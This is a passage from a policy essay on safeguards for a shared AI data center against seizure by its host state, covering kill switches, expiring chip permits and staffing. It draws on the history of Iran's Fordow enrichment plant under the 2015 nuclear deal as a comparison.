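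A host could attack the chips themselves. If a technician needed an hour to open and modify each one, 50 technicians working eight-hour days would need 20 days for 8,000 chips, which is more than the ten days of delay that the safeguards have to add. But a software flaw might unlock all the chips at once, and the host could start looking for such a flaw years in advance, using identical chips bought elsewhere. Ordinary commercial software already expires if the customer doesn't renew it, but nobody has shown that a chip's permit system can withstand a government that owns the building.

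Remote shutdown, often called a kill switch, appears in four of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, while offline licensing appears in three. If the switch works by sending a command to the chips, it would stop only a careless host, because the host can unplug the outside connection first. A chip that shuts down when it stops receiving a signal avoids this weakness, but it works the same way as an expiring permit.

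Governments would also worry about who controlled the switch, because a hacker or a hostile council member could use it to shut down another country's forecasts during a storm.

A host state that takes over a center becomes its operator, so cutting the power is no longer the reliable last resort that Koopmanschap and Barten describe. They consider it reliable because an operator can shut off all the chips in a facility from a single point, but that depends on the operator's cooperation. A neighbor could stop exporting electricity to the host, but by their rule of thumb the imagined climate center needs only about 8 megawatts, which a few large diesel generators could supply.

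The delays in this table are rough guesses for a host that has prepared well.

| Safeguard | Likely delay | How it fails | Available today? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small or neutral host | Days to weeks, to find people and parts | The host hires engineers or gets help from a larger state | Yes |
| Capacity spread over five countries | Run takes five times as long as on one big machine | Allies pool their centers, or others join the race | Yes |
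| Mixed staff | A few days | The host expels them and hires replacements | Yes |
| Foreign-owned switches | Days to weeks | The host borrows or imports replacements | Cages yes; quick permanent disabling probably needs new hardware |
| Expiring permits | Unlimited if secure, none if the host finds a flaw | The host breaks the chip's protection | Ordinary software yes; protection against a state needs new hardware |
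| Remote shutdown | None once the host cuts the connection | The command never arrives | Yes, but not in a form that resists the host |

With today's equipment, combining foreign engineers, foreign-owned switches and encrypted storage might delay a host state's use of the center by a week or two. That is close to the ten days needed, so the delay would be worth measuring. To test it, a working supercomputer center could send its foreign staff home for a few weeks, remove the top layer of switches, and ask a national team to get a large training job running as fast as it could.

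### Fordow

Iran's Fordow plant is the closest there has been to a full trial of turning a dangerous site into a research center. The plant is inside a mountain near Qom. Iran told the IAEA about it in September 2009, days before the United States, Britain and France revealed it publicly. Before the nuclear deal, it held about 3,000 centrifuges, 700 of them enriching uranium, according to Iran Watch's *Iran Nuclear Deal Timeline*.

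In July 2015, Iran agreed with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China to limit its nuclear program in return for relief from sanctions. The United States wanted to lengthen Iran's breakout time from two or three months to at least a year. Breakout time is how long Iran would need to produce enough weapon-grade uranium for one bomb, not counting the time to build it. The deal capped Iran's stock of enriched uranium at 300 kilograms and left 5,060 centrifuges at its main plant, Natanz.

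Under the deal's nuclear annex, published by the EU's diplomatic service, EEAS, Iran would convert Fordow into a nuclear, physics and technology center and invite foreign researchers. For 15 years, it would not enrich uranium there or keep any nuclear material on the site, and IAEA inspectors could visit daily. Iran would move about two-thirds of the centrifuges into monitored storage at Natanz.

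The other 1,044 stayed, in six linked groups called cascades. Russia and Iran would adapt two of the cascades to produce stable isotopes, which are used in medicine and industry. Two would stand idle. The last two would keep spinning without uranium until the isotope work was ready.

The limits took effect on January 16, 2016. The United States left the deal in May 2018 and restored its sanctions. In 2019 Iran began to break the limits one at a time, and the fourth step was at Fordow. Al-Monitor (2019) reported that Iran said it would continue until the countries still in the deal compensated it for the American sanctions.

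The IAEA's *November 2019 Board Report* (2019) describes the few steps Iran needed to begin enriching uranium at Fordow. On November 5, Iran asked inspectors to come the next day. On November 6, they confirmed that a cylinder of uranium had arrived from Natanz and that Iran had connected it to the two cascades that had been spinning since January 2016. Iran had not yet converted the two cascades meant for isotopes. Enrichment began on November 9, according to the Arms Control Association's *New IAEA Report Details Iran’s Retaliatory Moves*. That was three days after the uranium arrived and less than four years into the 15-year ban.

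The inspection system had worked, since Iran had even invited the inspectors to watch. But Iran's president had ordered enrichment to only 4.5 percent, far below the roughly 90 percent needed for weapons, and other governments responded with diplomacy. Iran began enriching to 20 percent at Fordow in January 2021 and to 60 percent in November 2022. In February 2023, a senior US defense official told Congress that Iran's breakout time was about 12 days.

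Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. On June 22, more than five and a half years after enrichment had resumed at Fordow, the United States hit the site with its largest bunker-busting bombs. The 12-day campaign destroyed or badly damaged Iran's enrichment plants, except for one at Isfahan that inspectors have never seen, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Another war began on February 28, 2026, and nuclear facilities were hit again, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*.

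Iran has not let inspectors back into the sites bombed in 2025. In September 2026, the IAEA's board reported Iran to the UN Security Council for the first time in 20 years (Murphy 2026, *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*). On November 19, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" and pressed it to readmit inspectors (Murphy 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*).

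Iran owned Fordow from the start, so it did not seize a shared plant. But an AI treaty could easily repeat the choice made by the deal's drafters, who gave the site a scientific purpose and left machines there that could be used for the old one again. A government that wanted to save an AI data center from closure might offer to convert it into a climate center while keeping every chip. The license should require the owner to remove any chips above the permitted number before the conversion, and the same should apply to a center whose license ends.

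The 1946 committee wanted danger signals that were "clear, simple, and vivid", and Iran avoided giving such a signal by moving in small steps. The host of an exempt center could do the same by delaying an inspector's visa, then blaming a faulty power meter, then asking for longer permits. The agreement should specify in advance which of these steps count as a takeover and what happens next.

The host might also say that other countries had broken the agreement first, as Iran argued with good reason in 2019. The IAEA group suggested that hosts of joint plants give up their right to withdraw from the wider treaty, or promise that if they do withdraw, they will return the equipment and let inspections continue. Such promises would make a violation more obvious, but a host willing to expel inspectors could break them too.

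### Where the comparison with uranium fails

Inspectors can count the material needed for a nuclear breakout. Iran couldn't restart enrichment at Fordow without bringing in a cylinder of uranium, so the nuclear deal banned nuclear material there. A training run is harder to block this way, because the text and program it needs can arrive over an ordinary internet connection or in a suitcase.

Enriched uranium lasts practically forever, but AI chips fall behind newer ones within a few years and eventually wear out. If a host seized a center and was cut off from new chips, the center would therefore lose value compared with what other countries could build. That loss matters less if everyone else's chips are under a cap. An exempt center could also become more dangerous as it aged, because training methods keep improving.

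An exempt center can be used remotely, whereas uranium has to leave the plant before anyone can use it. This makes international sharing easier, because a country can benefit from a center without hosting one, and locations can be chosen more for security than for scientific needs. But a host could also take over part of the machine without expelling anyone, by secretly giving remote access to a team in another city. Watching the host's own AI engineers wouldn't be enough, because the team could come from an ally that has no large computers.

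The most important difference from uranium enrichment is that a trained model can be copied. Bombs could still damage Fordow's centrifuges after years of enrichment, and inspectors who got back in could look for the uranium and weigh it. Once a host has sent a forbidden model abroad, destroying the center would stop further training there but leave the host with the model. A promise to return the equipment wouldn't help either. Even a host that sincerely agreed to delete the model couldn't prove it had deleted every copy.
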